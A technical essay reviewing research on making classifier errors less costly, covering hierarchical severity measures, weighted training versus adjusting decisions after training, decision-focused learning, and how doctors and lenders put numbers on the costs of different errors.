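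Karthik and colleagues preferred to average severity over all images, as ImageNet's organisers had done. On that measure, no earlier method was significantly better than cross-entropy. Even the gain from weak settings on iNaturalist disappeared when the team changed how they cropped the training images, which improved cross-entropy's results. Cross-entropy then got 40.4% of images wrong, with an average severity of 0.96 over all images, against 41.8% and 0.98 for weak soft labels. So on these two collections, training that treated all errors alike did not produce noticeably worse errors than training with a hierarchy.

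### Applying the costs after training

Karthik and colleagues suggested training with ordinary cross-entropy and then, when the trained model classifies new images, choosing the class with the lowest expected error severity. This is Elkan's rule, with severity as the cost. Suppose a model gives "lamppost" a probability of 0.40, "car" 0.35 and "bus" 0.25. Confusing a car with a bus has a severity of 1, and confusing either with a lamppost has a severity of 2. The expected severity is 1.20 for answering "lamppost", 1.05 for "car" and 1.15 for "bus". The best answer is therefore "car", even though "lamppost" is the most probable class.

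This rule only slightly reduced the severity of the networks' top answers. The researchers proved that it never changes the top answer if the model gives one class a probability above 0.5, which modern networks often do. Suppose "car" has more than half the probability, and consider switching to another class. Let h be the height of the lowest category that contains both. The switch adds h to the cost if the photo shows a car. It saves at most h if the photo shows something else in that category, and nothing if the photo shows something outside it. Since a car is more likely than everything else combined, switching raises the expected cost.

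The proof requires the costs to be heights in a tree, so it doesn't apply to very lopsided costs. In the pneumonia example, "healthy" had a probability of 95%, and the right decision was still to act. A service that weighted calling a person a gorilla 1,000 times as heavily as the reverse error would also reject many labels with probabilities above 50%. The small gain Karthik and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that applying costs at test time would do little for Google's problem.

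The rule helped much more when the model listed several candidate classes, as a search tool might. It brought the top 5 or top 20 classes closer to the true one in the hierarchy, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also worked much better than the modified losses when the researchers randomly shuffled the classes in the hierarchy, because the network didn't have to learn the new arrangement. In *Hier-COS*, Sani and Anand (2025) criticise the measure used to score the lists because it ignores the order of the classes. In their example, the best and worst possible orderings of the same 20 classes both scored 2.06. The rule may therefore fill the list with more closely related classes without putting them in a good order.

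Weighing errors by severity at test time also requires reliable probabilities, and the choice of training loss made a large difference to how reliable they were. On the ImageNet subset, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right was 1.6 percentage points for cross-entropy, 4.0 for hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5 and 59.0 for soft labels with β = 5. A standard correction after training reduced the last two figures to 2.6 and 10.9.

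The formulas explain much of this difference. Each term of hierarchical cross-entropy is an ordinary cross-entropy for one choice in the tree, so the expected loss is still lowest at the true probabilities. Soft labels change the target itself. With 608 classes and β = 5, the true class gets less than 20% of the target probability, even when there is no doubt about what the photo shows, because the small shares of the many wrong classes add up. Outputs trained to match such targets are a poor starting point for someone who wants to weigh errors differently later. The two-class experiments by Autor and colleagues suggest the same.

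*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) extends the test-time approach by deriving the best decision rule for different hierarchical measures. Some of these rules can answer with a broader category, so a system that can't tell a car from a bus could answer "vehicle".

### Results from newer models

More recent models can make milder mistakes even when nobody has specified which mistakes are worse. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, studied CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. On ImageNet, CLIP made fewer highly severe mistakes than networks trained on ImageNet's labels with cross-entropy. Captions may help because they carry information about how things are related. But CLIP also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

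Applying hierarchical costs at test time barely changed CLIP's results. On ImageNet, the average severity of a mistake fell from 5.46 to 5.39, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 76.5%. Liang and Davis did slightly better by having a language model describe how each class looks different from related ones, then using those descriptions to classify images. Severity fell to 5.38 and accuracy rose to 77.1%.

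*Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) provides newer evidence in favour of training with a hierarchy. It compared a network that learned to identify only the species of diatoms, which are microscopic algae, with one that also learned the broader groups they belong to. Each network got 67 of 219 test images wrong, but the first chose a species from the wrong genus 22 times and the second only five times. Because both made the same number of mistakes, extra mild errors can't explain the difference. The test was small, though, and related diatom species often look alike.

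Sani and Anand changed the network more extensively, giving related classes shared directions in the space where it represents images. Their method improved on earlier methods' hierarchical scores and had better accuracy on three of four collections. The loss of accuracy that Bertinetto and colleagues saw may therefore come from particular methods rather than from making mistakes milder.

For models that describe whole scenes in words, a tree of classes is less useful for measuring severity. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) instead compares models' descriptions with those written by people. Missing, misidentifying or inventing an object made a description differ more from the human ones than a mistake about where things were. Multimodal language models, which handle both images and text, made fewer errors of every type than earlier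 systems. However, similarity to a human description does not measure harm, because a caption could match on almost every detail and still contain one deeply offensive word.

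## Should the costs of errors shape the training or the decision afterwards?

Suppose a hospital decides that missing a pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Its developers can build this ratio into training by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. Or they can train with ordinary cross-entropy and apply the ratio afterwards, by flagging an image when the model's predicted probability of pneumonia reaches 0.01 instead of 0.5. Both approaches are forms of cost-sensitive learning, which accounts for some errors being worse than others. They would lead to the same decisions with a perfect model, but not with real ones. Which approach does better depends on the model and the kind of decision.

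### Converting a threshold into a weight

Elkan proved how to translate one approach into the other. Suppose a learning method produces a classifier that acts at probability p₀, while the clinic wants it to act at p*. The developers should multiply the number of negative examples, here the healthy lungs, by

p*/(1 − p*) × (1 − p₀)/p₀

For p₀ = 0.5 and p* = 0.01, the factor is 1/99. The developers can give each healthy image a weight of 1/99, or keep only one healthy image in 99. Using every pneumonia image 99 times has the same effect and discards no images.

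The rule works because of what a weighted model learns to output. If a patient's true probability of pneumonia is q, a model that minimises the weighted cross-entropy perfectly outputs

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The weighted model's output is above 0.5 exactly when q is above 0.01. For a patient with q = 0.05, the weighted model outputs about 0.84, which the clinic compares with 0.5, while an ordinary model outputs 0.05, which the clinic compares with 0.01. The clinic acts in both cases. Autor and colleagues show that dividing each class's output by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, recovers the original probabilities. Here, this turns 0.84 back into 0.05.

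Elkan still advised developers to leave the training data unchanged, for reasons specific to the methods of 2001. A Bayesian classifier learns a separate description of each class and combines these descriptions with how common each class is. Deleting healthy images changes only how common the classes appear to be, which developers could correct by hand. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests. Elkan proved that under one rule for choosing the tests, the balance of classes doesn't affect the choice, and argued that it usually has little effect under other rules. Class balance matters more in pruning, which trims a tree after it has grown. If pneumonia is rare, a standard pruning method often reduces the tree to one that labels everybody healthy.

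An early experiment also found the approaches interchangeable. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) reported that resampling the data, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged. All three methods therefore offered the same trade-offs. But neither this result nor Elkan's arguments establish what happens in a modern neural network, where the weights given to errors affect every step of training.

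### A test with weights of 99 to 1

Autor and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. They followed the CheXNeXt training procedure, but used only the 91,324 chest X-rays with a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and had the network choose one label per image. In each of four experiments, they gave one finding 99 times the weight of any other class: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or infiltration (hazy patches in the lung). In a fifth, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

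They also trained a transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos in 10 and 100 classes. Here they gave the 99-fold weight to the class that was hardest to recognise, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They trained every network five times with the weights and five times without.

After ordinary training, the researchers adjusted the outputs with the formula above, extended to many classes. If the network gives class y probability q_y and the class has weight w_y, the adjusted output is w_y q_y divided by the sum of these products over all classes. They compared the two approaches on two measures. The first was the weighted loss, which weighted training minimises, so lower is better. The second was classification utility, which gives credit for correct answers, with 99 times as much for the emphasised class, so higher is better.

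| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: later adjustment | Utility: weighted training | Utility: later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-rays, inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
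| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on it than networks trained without the weights and adjusted afterwards. For every finding except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best of the five weighted runs. For pneumonia, the adjusted networks had a lower weighted loss after every pass through the data.

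The differences in utility were smaller. To three decimal places, there was no difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and the difference for cats was 0.001. The researchers expected this because utility changes only when the network's final answer changes. Even for pneumonia, the worst adjusted run only equalled the best weighted run, at 0.296.

The experiments support applying the costs after training, but ignoring them was worse than applying them at either stage. Without the adjustment, the ordinary pneumonia networks did clearly worse than the weighted ones on both measures.

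These experiments cover only two kinds of image data and very uneven weights, so a clinic that considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm can learn little from them. The pneumonia figures also rest on few patients. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 images, and the same rate would give about 55 test images. The researchers picked each run's best result on the test images, which makes both approaches look better than they are, though the constant gap for pneumonia suggests that this didn't decide the outcome. Three of the researchers had earlier trained networks only to tell pneumonia from no pneumonia, the kind of yes-or-no question many clinics face, and found a statistically significant but small effect.

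### Why would heavy weights make a network learn less?

To explain the result, Autor and colleagues distinguish between choosing an answer based on what the model has already learned and learning to tell cases apart. A loss rewards both. Weights of 99 to 1 reward the right choices, but they also push almost every output towards the emphasised class. Under the formula, a patient with a 10% probability of pneumonia gets an output of 0.92, one with 50% gets 0.99 and one with 90% gets 0.999. The outputs for 50% and 90% hardly differ, so training rewards the network little for learning to tell those patients apart.

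Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a probability of 50%, then learns to split the group into halves at 10% and 90%. By their formulas, this lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%.

Near the clinic's threshold, the effect reverses. If the model learns to split a group of patients at 1% risk into halves at 0.1% and 1.9%, ordinary cross-entropy falls by 9% and the weighted loss by 21%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can increase the reward for learning at extreme probabilities, which is where a clinic that acts at 1% should want it. Most patients have a low probability of a finding as rare as pneumonia, so the flattening of high probabilities can't easily explain the whole result.

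The other classes may explain more of the effect. Each has only 1/99 of pneumonia's weight, so learning to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung barely reduces the loss. What the network would otherwise have learned from those images might also have helped it recognise pneumonia. This explanation would fit the much smaller effect in the yes-or-no version.

Noise is another possible cause of the harm. With 99-to-1 weights, the 190 or so pneumonia images carry almost a quarter of the total weight in training, so peculiarities of a few images can have a large influence. Autor and colleagues considered a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They rejected it because it would mean that ordinary training should do better even without the later adjustment. But unadjusted outputs are fitted to a different target, so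 they would do badly on the weighted loss however much the network had learned. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the weights did harm than of how they did it.

### Models too simple to fit the truth

Adjusting decisions after training can use only what the model has learned, and a simple model may have learned the wrong thing. An early sign of this appeared in simulations by Buja and colleagues and by Gopalan and colleagues, where the best straight boundary between acting and not acting changed angle as the costs changed. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, proved that no threshold can correct such a model.

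In one example, each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability of a "yes" is the logistic function of 2x₁/x₂. If both errors cost the same, the right rule is to act when x₁ is above 0. If a missed case costs five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for x₁ becomes about −0.80x₂. On a graph with x₁ along the bottom, the first boundary is vertical and the second slants. A linear model trained on cross-entropy predicts from x₁ alone, so all its boundaries are vertical. Changing its threshold only moves the boundary left or right, so it can't produce the slanted one.

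Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that training with a different family of losses does find the slanted line. These losses, called embeddings, consist of straight segments and lead the model towards the best decision instead of the true probability. One example is a hinge loss with unequal weights. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the right boundary. It doesn't extend to weighted cross-entropy, for which the researchers found a counterexample, so multiplying the usual loss by the costs isn't guaranteed to fix the problem even for simple models.

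They then trained linear models on 500 examples at a time, averaging over 100 repetitions. Lower costs are better:

| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, threshold search | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated example, two classes | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German credit, two classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Student performance, three classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
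| Diabetes, three classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

On the credit data, searching for a better threshold achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement, and the rest required different training. The costs come from a table that Elkan had criticised as economically incoherent, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating what a bank would save. The weighted model had a lower cost, but accuracy fell from 69% to 50%.

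With three classes, no approach was clearly best. The differences on the diabetes data are smaller than the uncertainty in each average, and on the student data the threshold search worsened the results. The researchers suspect that good thresholds are hard to find with more than two classes. Autor and colleagues avoided that difficulty by calculating the adjusted answer directly from the weights, so the poor three-class results are weak evidence about their method.

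A similar comparison is missing for a version of the credit task in which the model could pass a case to a human reviewer at a cost of 0.5. The average cost was 0.699 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.581 with weighted cross-entropy and 0.538 with the embedding loss. Finocchiaro and colleagues didn't try adjusting the decisions after training because they considered it debatable how a threshold search should work. But the thresholds follow directly from choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. With the costs they used, the bank should lend if the probability of default is below 10%, refuse if it is above 50%, and ask the reviewer in between. Without a test of this rule, it is unclear how much of the gain required special training.

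When the researchers replaced the linear models with a four-layer neural network, the embedding loss still performed best or close to best, but its advantage shrank. Buja and colleagues had expected flexible models to gain less from a tailored loss.

### Decisions that share a budget

A threshold treats each case separately, but a bank's fraud team that can check only 100 payments a day has to compare payments with each other. The bank can still account for costs after training by ranking payments by the money it expects to lose on each. A €100 payment with a 30% probability of fraud has an expected loss of €30, while a €2,000 payment with a 5% probability has an expected loss of €100. The team should check the larger payment first, even though it is less likely to be fraudulent.

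The argument for changing the training is that an ordinary classifier is trained to give payments that nobody will check as much weight as those that someone will. In *A New Perspective on Classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) trained a model to put the most valuable cases at the top of a list. If w₁ is the probability that the team has time to check at least one case, w₂ at least two, and so on, the expected profit of a list is w₁ times the payoff of its first case, plus w₂ times the payoff of its second, and so on. Training on this sum gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the list.

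One study compared four models built from decision trees on 14 datasets about fraud, lending, marketing and customer churn. The number of cases a team could handle varied around a median of 100. Expected precision is the share of handled cases that turn out to be true positives, such as actual fraud.

| Model | Expected precision | Expected profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.496 | 0.212 |
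| Classifier, trained on costs | 0.587 | 0.294 |
| Ranking model, outcomes only | 0.656 | 0.247 |
| Ranking model, payoffs included | 0.609 | 0.359 |

The fairest evidence for training for the budget is precision, which doesn't depend on payoffs. Ranking raised it from 0.496 to 0.656 with the same information. The profit comparison is less fair to the ordinary classifier, because Vanderschueren and colleagues describe sorting its cases by probability of success, apparently without multiplying by the payoff as was done in the fraud example. The gap between 0.212 and 0.359 therefore reflects both ranking and accounting for payoffs, and a bank could get at least part of the improvement from payoffs without retraining.

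### Forecasts that feed an optimiser

In many businesses, no person looks at the prediction. For example, a delivery company forecasts the travel time on every road, and an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan within the constraints, uses those forecasts to pick the route. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise. In decision-focused learning, developers train the forecasting model on the quality of the resulting plan instead of the accuracy of the forecast.

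Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave this idea its best-known loss. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the forecast, and w\*(ĉ) the plan that the optimiser chooses when it receives the forecast. The "Smart Predict, then Optimize" loss, or SPO loss, is

c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

The SPO loss, also called regret, is the actual cost of the chosen plan minus what the best plan would have cost.

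Suppose a van can take a motorway, which will take 20 minutes today, or a back road, which will take 25. Two models forecast the times:

| | Motorway | Back road | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 20 | 25 | | Motorway | |
| Forecast A | 24 | 23 | 20 | Back road | 5 |
| Forecast B | 40 | 60 | 1,625 | Motorway | 0 |

Forecast A is within four minutes on both roads, but it ranks the slower road as faster, so the driver's trip takes five minutes longer than necessary. Forecast B has much larger errors but still leads to the best route. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes the general point that a large error may leave a decision unchanged, while a small one near the boundary between two decisions can cause a large loss.

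The SPO loss is hard to train on directly because, like the 0-1 loss, it stays the same until the forecast is wrong enough to change the plan, and then it jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that the 0-1 loss is a special case of the SPO loss. To make training easier, they built a convex surrogate, SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss. With two routes, the true gap is the actual time on the slower road minus the actual time on the faster one, and the predicted gap is the forecast time for the same slower road minus the forecast time for the other. SPO+ is the true gap minus twice the predicted gap, or zero if that is negative. If the true gap is 5 minutes, forecast A, which predicts a gap of −1 minute, has a loss of 5 + 2 = 7, and forecast B, which predicts a gap of 20 minutes, has a loss of zero. Unlike the SPO loss, SPO+ has a slope that training can follow whenever the predicted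 gap is less than half the true gap.

In problems like this one, the cost of a plan is a sum of road costs, so the best plan depends only on the average cost of each road under the day's conditions. A model that predicts those averages correctly leads to the best decisions whatever loss it was trained on. Decision-focused training has an advantage when the model can't predict them correctly. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with one road of fixed cost and another whose cost follows a curve. A straight line fitted by squared error follows the data closely but puts the point for switching roads near 4 on the horizontal axis, when it should be near 1. A line that fits much worse puts it in the right place. In their experiments, Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise found that the benefit of their method generally grew as the linear model became less suited to the data.

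Liu explains that decision-focused training tends to learn more slowly when the model is suited to the data, because the decision discards information. A forecast of 40 and 60 minutes and a perfect forecast of 20 and 25 both have an SPO loss of zero, so training on that loss doesn't favor the perfect forecast, while training on squared error would. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, for problems with smooth solutions, the slope of the regret is the slope of the squared error with the parts that don't affect the decision removed. In the van example, an error that adds ten minutes to both roads would be removed.

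Costs can be applied after training only if the model's forecast contains the information the decision needs. If a shop loses nine times as much on each missed newspaper sale as on each unsold copy, it should stock enough to meet demand on 90% of days. It can't work out that number from average demand alone. The developers could train the model to predict the number directly, or train it to predict how likely each level of demand is and apply the costs afterwards.

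### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments give decision-focused learning mixed support. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) compared it with ordinary training on three tasks and reported that it led to better decisions on all of them. But results varied greatly among the decision-focused versions. On an investment task, a version that made a single forecast earned an average return of 0.07%, while one that generated many possible outcomes earned nearly 4%. For this task, representing uncertainty was at least as important as training on the decision.

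*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) found much smaller differences in a test on driving scenes. It compared two methods for choosing which scenes should get heavier processing when the compute budget covers only 5% to 50% of them. One was decision-focused, and the other was a plain regression model that predicted a number for each scene. Their results differed by at most about one percentage point, relative to the loss from giving every scene the lighter processing. Most of the differences could have been due to chance, so the simpler regression model was a reasonable choice in this case.

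SAHELI, a maternal and child health project that ran from 2020 to 2025, shows why a team might still want the more complicated approach. The programme aimed to keep mothers listening to its health messages, but its staff could give extra attention to only some of them. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), the original model learned to predict how each woman's listening would change, and a formula turned those predictions into priorities. Better predictions didn't necessarily lead to more listening. The decision-focused version was trained on the whole process, from the predictions to the priorities to the amount of listening those priorities would have produced. That amount had to be estimated from records collected under a different policy, so the model can only be as good as the estimate.

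Training on decisions also has practical drawbacks. The optimiser may have to solve a new problem at every training step, which is slow for large problems, so researchers have looked for alternatives such as the one in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026). *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that gradient estimates can vary so much that training fluctuates, and that the model can overfit to the decisions in its training data.

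Developers who train a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to must still choose how much weight to give different bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) points out that existing methods for minimising regret target its average. A delivery company might prefer slightly slower routes on most days if this prevented disastrous routes on a few days. The paper proposes minimising the average regret over the worst cases instead, for example the worst 5%.

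### One model for many costs

Tailored training works for one set of costs. Gopalan and colleagues designed a predictor, which they call an omnipredictor, to work for many. It is calibrated within many overlapping groups. Once a user has chosen a loss, a simple formula turns the predictions into actions without going back to the data. These actions do nearly as well as the best model in a comparison class, such as all linear models of a certain size.

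A model trained to minimise one loss usually doesn't provide enough information to minimise a different one afterwards. Gopalan and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 with a probability of 40% and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The average, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45), has the lowest expected squared error, while the median, about 0.83, has the lowest expected absolute error. Knowing only one of these values isn't enough to calculate the other.

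Calibration within groups, or multicalibration, came from research on fairness. A model could be calibrated for all patients together and still overestimate the risk for young women while underestimating it for older men. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list.

The algorithm that builds an omnipredictor needs a weak learner, a method that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever the comparison class contains a fairly good one. It applies the weak learner repeatedly and combines the resulting rules into a branching program, which sends each case through a series of tests. In general, the omnipredictor can't belong to the simple comparison class, so a team that must use a linear model can't have one. The guarantee compares the predictor only with that class, so if every linear model is poor, an omnipredictor for linear models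 may be poor too. The guarantee can also fail for non-convex losses.

Finocchiaro and colleagues add that rich models are often impractical on small devices, or in advertising auctions, where a system has to answer very quickly. Their case for tailored losses is strongest in those settings.

### Choosing where to apply the costs

A team with a flexible model, plenty of data and well-calibrated probabilities should normally train with an ordinary proper loss and apply the costs afterwards. A hospital that does this can revise its cost ratio from 99 to 50 by changing only the decision threshold, from 0.01 to about 0.02. The case for this approach is stronger if different users have different costs, if the costs may change, or if the important class is so rare that heavy weights would make training depend on a few examples.

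Tailored training makes more sense if the model has to be small, the costs are stable, and the remaining errors change decisions. The case can be stronger when decisions share a budget or are made by an optimiser, because many predictions may then not affect any decision. Training can also be partly tailored. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the SPO loss with squared error, which would discourage forecasts as far off as 40 and 60 minutes for roads that take 20 and 25. Liu points out that costs can also guide data collection. If the right decision changes near one value, new examples near that value are more useful than examples where the decision is already clear.

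Few teams can know in advance whether their model is flexible enough, so the practical test is to train one model with the error costs and one without, then compare the total cost of their decisions on new cases. The decisions of the model trained without the costs should be fully adjusted afterwards, including for payoffs, budgets and any option to ask a person. Otherwise the other model may do better only because its decisions alone reflect the costs.

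## Who can say what an error costs?

The 99-to-1 ratio for pneumonia in the examples so far is an assumption. To replace it with a real figure, someone has to know what can happen after each kind of error, how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be, and for whom.

For example, doctors must decide whether to treat patients who seem to have tuberculosis but have a negative sputum test. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014) uses probabilities from published studies. Untreated, the disease kills about 55% of patients and leaves 19% ill. The treatment kills about 0.09% and makes 5.8% seriously ill. The researchers asked 242 doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh to rate how bad these illnesses are on a scale where death is 100%. The median answers were 25% for illness from the disease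 and 60% for illness from the drugs.

harm of a missed case = 55 + 0.25 × 19 ≈ 60

harm of needless treatment = 0.09 + 0.60 × 5.8 ≈ 3.6

A missed case is therefore about 17 times as bad as needless treatment. When the researchers calculated the ratio separately for each doctor, the median was 16. Their formula covers only harm to the patient. An untreated patient can also infect other people, and including that harm would raise the ratio.

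Engineers usually have none of these numbers. A collection of labelled X-rays doesn't record what happened to the patients afterwards. Clinicians know what a hospital does after a positive or negative result, and patients know what the consequences are like to live with. When a benefit payment stops by mistake, a caseworker knows what happens next, the claimant knows what a month without money is like, and a lawyer knows what rights of appeal there are. These people may work in the same organisation as the engineers, or deal with it every day, without taking part in development. *Cost-informed dimensionality reduction for structural digital twin technologies* (2024) describes a similar problem in managing engineering structures, where an unnecessary inspection has a clear price but other costs are uncertain or ill-defined, and developers would probably need estimates from domain experts.

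Experts can be wrong about the facts too. The doctors in the tuberculosis study put the risk of dying from the treatment at 0.7%, about eight times the published figure. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* reports a survey in which clinicians estimated how likely a treatment was to prevent a stroke in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. Their median answer was 50%, and the right answer was about 1%. To set a sound cost ratio, a hospital therefore needs published data on how often each outcome occurs as well as its doctors' judgement.

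### The lender, the applicant and society

Even people who agree on the facts may rank the errors differently. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that helps decide who gets a loan. The lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, applicants want approval either way, and society wants the system to treat groups fairly.

The usual loss functions only partly match the lender's interests. They penalise any gap between the prediction and what happened, as the lender would want, but cross-entropy treats a missed default and a wrongly predicted one alike, while a default may cost the lender much more than a lost customer. Applicants don't welcome a correct prediction of default, since it leads to a refusal, but the refusal may be better for them, because a loan they can't repay could leave them worse off.

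*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a real model for approving loans for solar panels to poor people in rural India. The application form included the applicant's surname, which in that region strongly indicates religion and caste. Using the surname made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. An ordinary cost matrix can't represent this harm because it assigns one number to each kind of error, regardless of who is harmed. Removing the surname wouldn't guarantee fairness either, since other answers on the form may be correlated with caste.

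### Machines with too many possible outcomes

A loan decision has few possible outcomes, and it is often obvious which are bad. Varshney and Alemzadeh think people can assign costs to the outcomes of many such decisions. They consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes for surgical robots and self-driving cars, let alone ask anyone what each would cost. Accidents in robotic surgery often result from a combination of causes, such as a faulty instrument, something the surgeon did and the patient's medical history. The same misjudgement of tissue thickness could be harmless at one moment and serious at another.

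Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest learning about the costs from past accidents instead. Alemzadeh had analysed 14 years of robotic surgery reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database to find out what caused the incidents, how severe they were and how the surgical teams recovered. Such records can direct attention to the failures that have hurt patients. They can't reveal failures that haven't happened yet or that nobody reported, so the two researchers also recommend simulating rare hazards.

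### Asking at what risk a doctor would act

For a yes-or-no decision, an expert can supply a cost ratio without naming any costs. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how, with the example of prostate biopsies. A man and his doctor would probably agree that he doesn't need a biopsy if his risk of aggressive cancer is 1%, and they would agree that he does if it is 99%. An interviewer can move these two numbers closer together until the doctor is no longer sure.

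A doctor might say they would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which puts the threshold for a biopsy at a 10% risk of such a cancer. Nine men then have an unnecessary biopsy for each cancer found, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This reverses Elkan's calculation, which derives a threshold from the costs. In general, a threshold of t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, so a threshold of 20% implies a ratio of 4 to 1.

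The threshold a doctor gives reflects both values and beliefs about how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, and 1% of the people who take it have a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The benefit equals the harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. The implied ratio would rise from 9 to 19, even though the side effect and the heart attack were still judged equally bad. A doctor who overestimates a treatment's benefit will therefore give a threshold that is too low.

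More elaborate techniques include the standard gamble, in which people choose between living in a certain state of health and taking a gamble that could restore full health or kill them. According to *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, nobody has shown that any technique is better than the others, and the standard gamble is slow and can give biased results.

### Do people answer consistently?

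In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 214 doctors when they would give hospital patients a drug that prevents some blood clots but can cause bleeding. They measured the doctors' risk threshold in two ways. The median probability of a clot that doctors considered "high risk" was 5%. The doctors also said how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot, and the researchers converted the median answer, 50, to a threshold of 5.4%. That conversion fits a drug that prevents 37% of clots, the figure in an earlier version of the paper. With the final version's figure of 46%, the threshold would be about 4.3%.

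The medians were close, but individual doctors were not consistent. In the earlier version, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the correlation between a doctor's two answers was −0.05, so knowing one answer was practically no help in predicting the other.

Neither answer matched what doctors at the same hospitals had done. In patient records, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 1.25% got the drug, which implies a ratio of 79 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. An analysis that added up benefits, harms and money gave a threshold of 1.0%, or 0.3% if it ignored money. Only 3.4% of patients were above the 5.4% threshold, while 26% were above 1.25% and all patients were above 0.3%.

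The survey itself may explain part of the gap. The first question had a scale from 0% to 10%, and the median answer was 5%, the midpoint. A doctor might also give the drug at a 1% risk without calling that risk high.

The tuberculosis study found a similar spread. When the doctors rated how bad each error was on a 10-point scale, the median ratio was 3, compared with 16 from the calculation with published probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with the doctors' own estimates gave 33, and including their regret about deaths caused by a wrong decision gave 48. The corresponding thresholds range from 25% down to 2%. A patient with a 10% probability of tuberculosis would go untreated under the first ratio but be treated under the other three. Part of the spread comes from the 10-point scale, which leaves little room for ratios as high as 48. The review *The therapeutic threshold in clinical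 decision-making for TB* found only five studies that had estimated the threshold.

People can also answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time. Those who found the decisions harder tended to change their answers more often.

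### Choosing between classifiers

People may find it easier to say which of two classifiers they prefer than to say how many times worse one error is than the other. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for working out that ratio from such choices.

In a version for cancer diagnosis, developers first train a model to estimate each patient's probability of cancer, then apply thresholds of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% to produce five classifiers. A doctor sees how many cancers each classifier finds and misses, and how many healthy people it flags and clears, then picks the better one from each neighbouring pair. If the doctor always weighs missed cancers against false alarms in the same ratio, the classifiers get better as the threshold approaches the ideal one and worse beyond it. Four choices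 are therefore enough to discard half the range, and repeating the process within the remaining half narrows it further.

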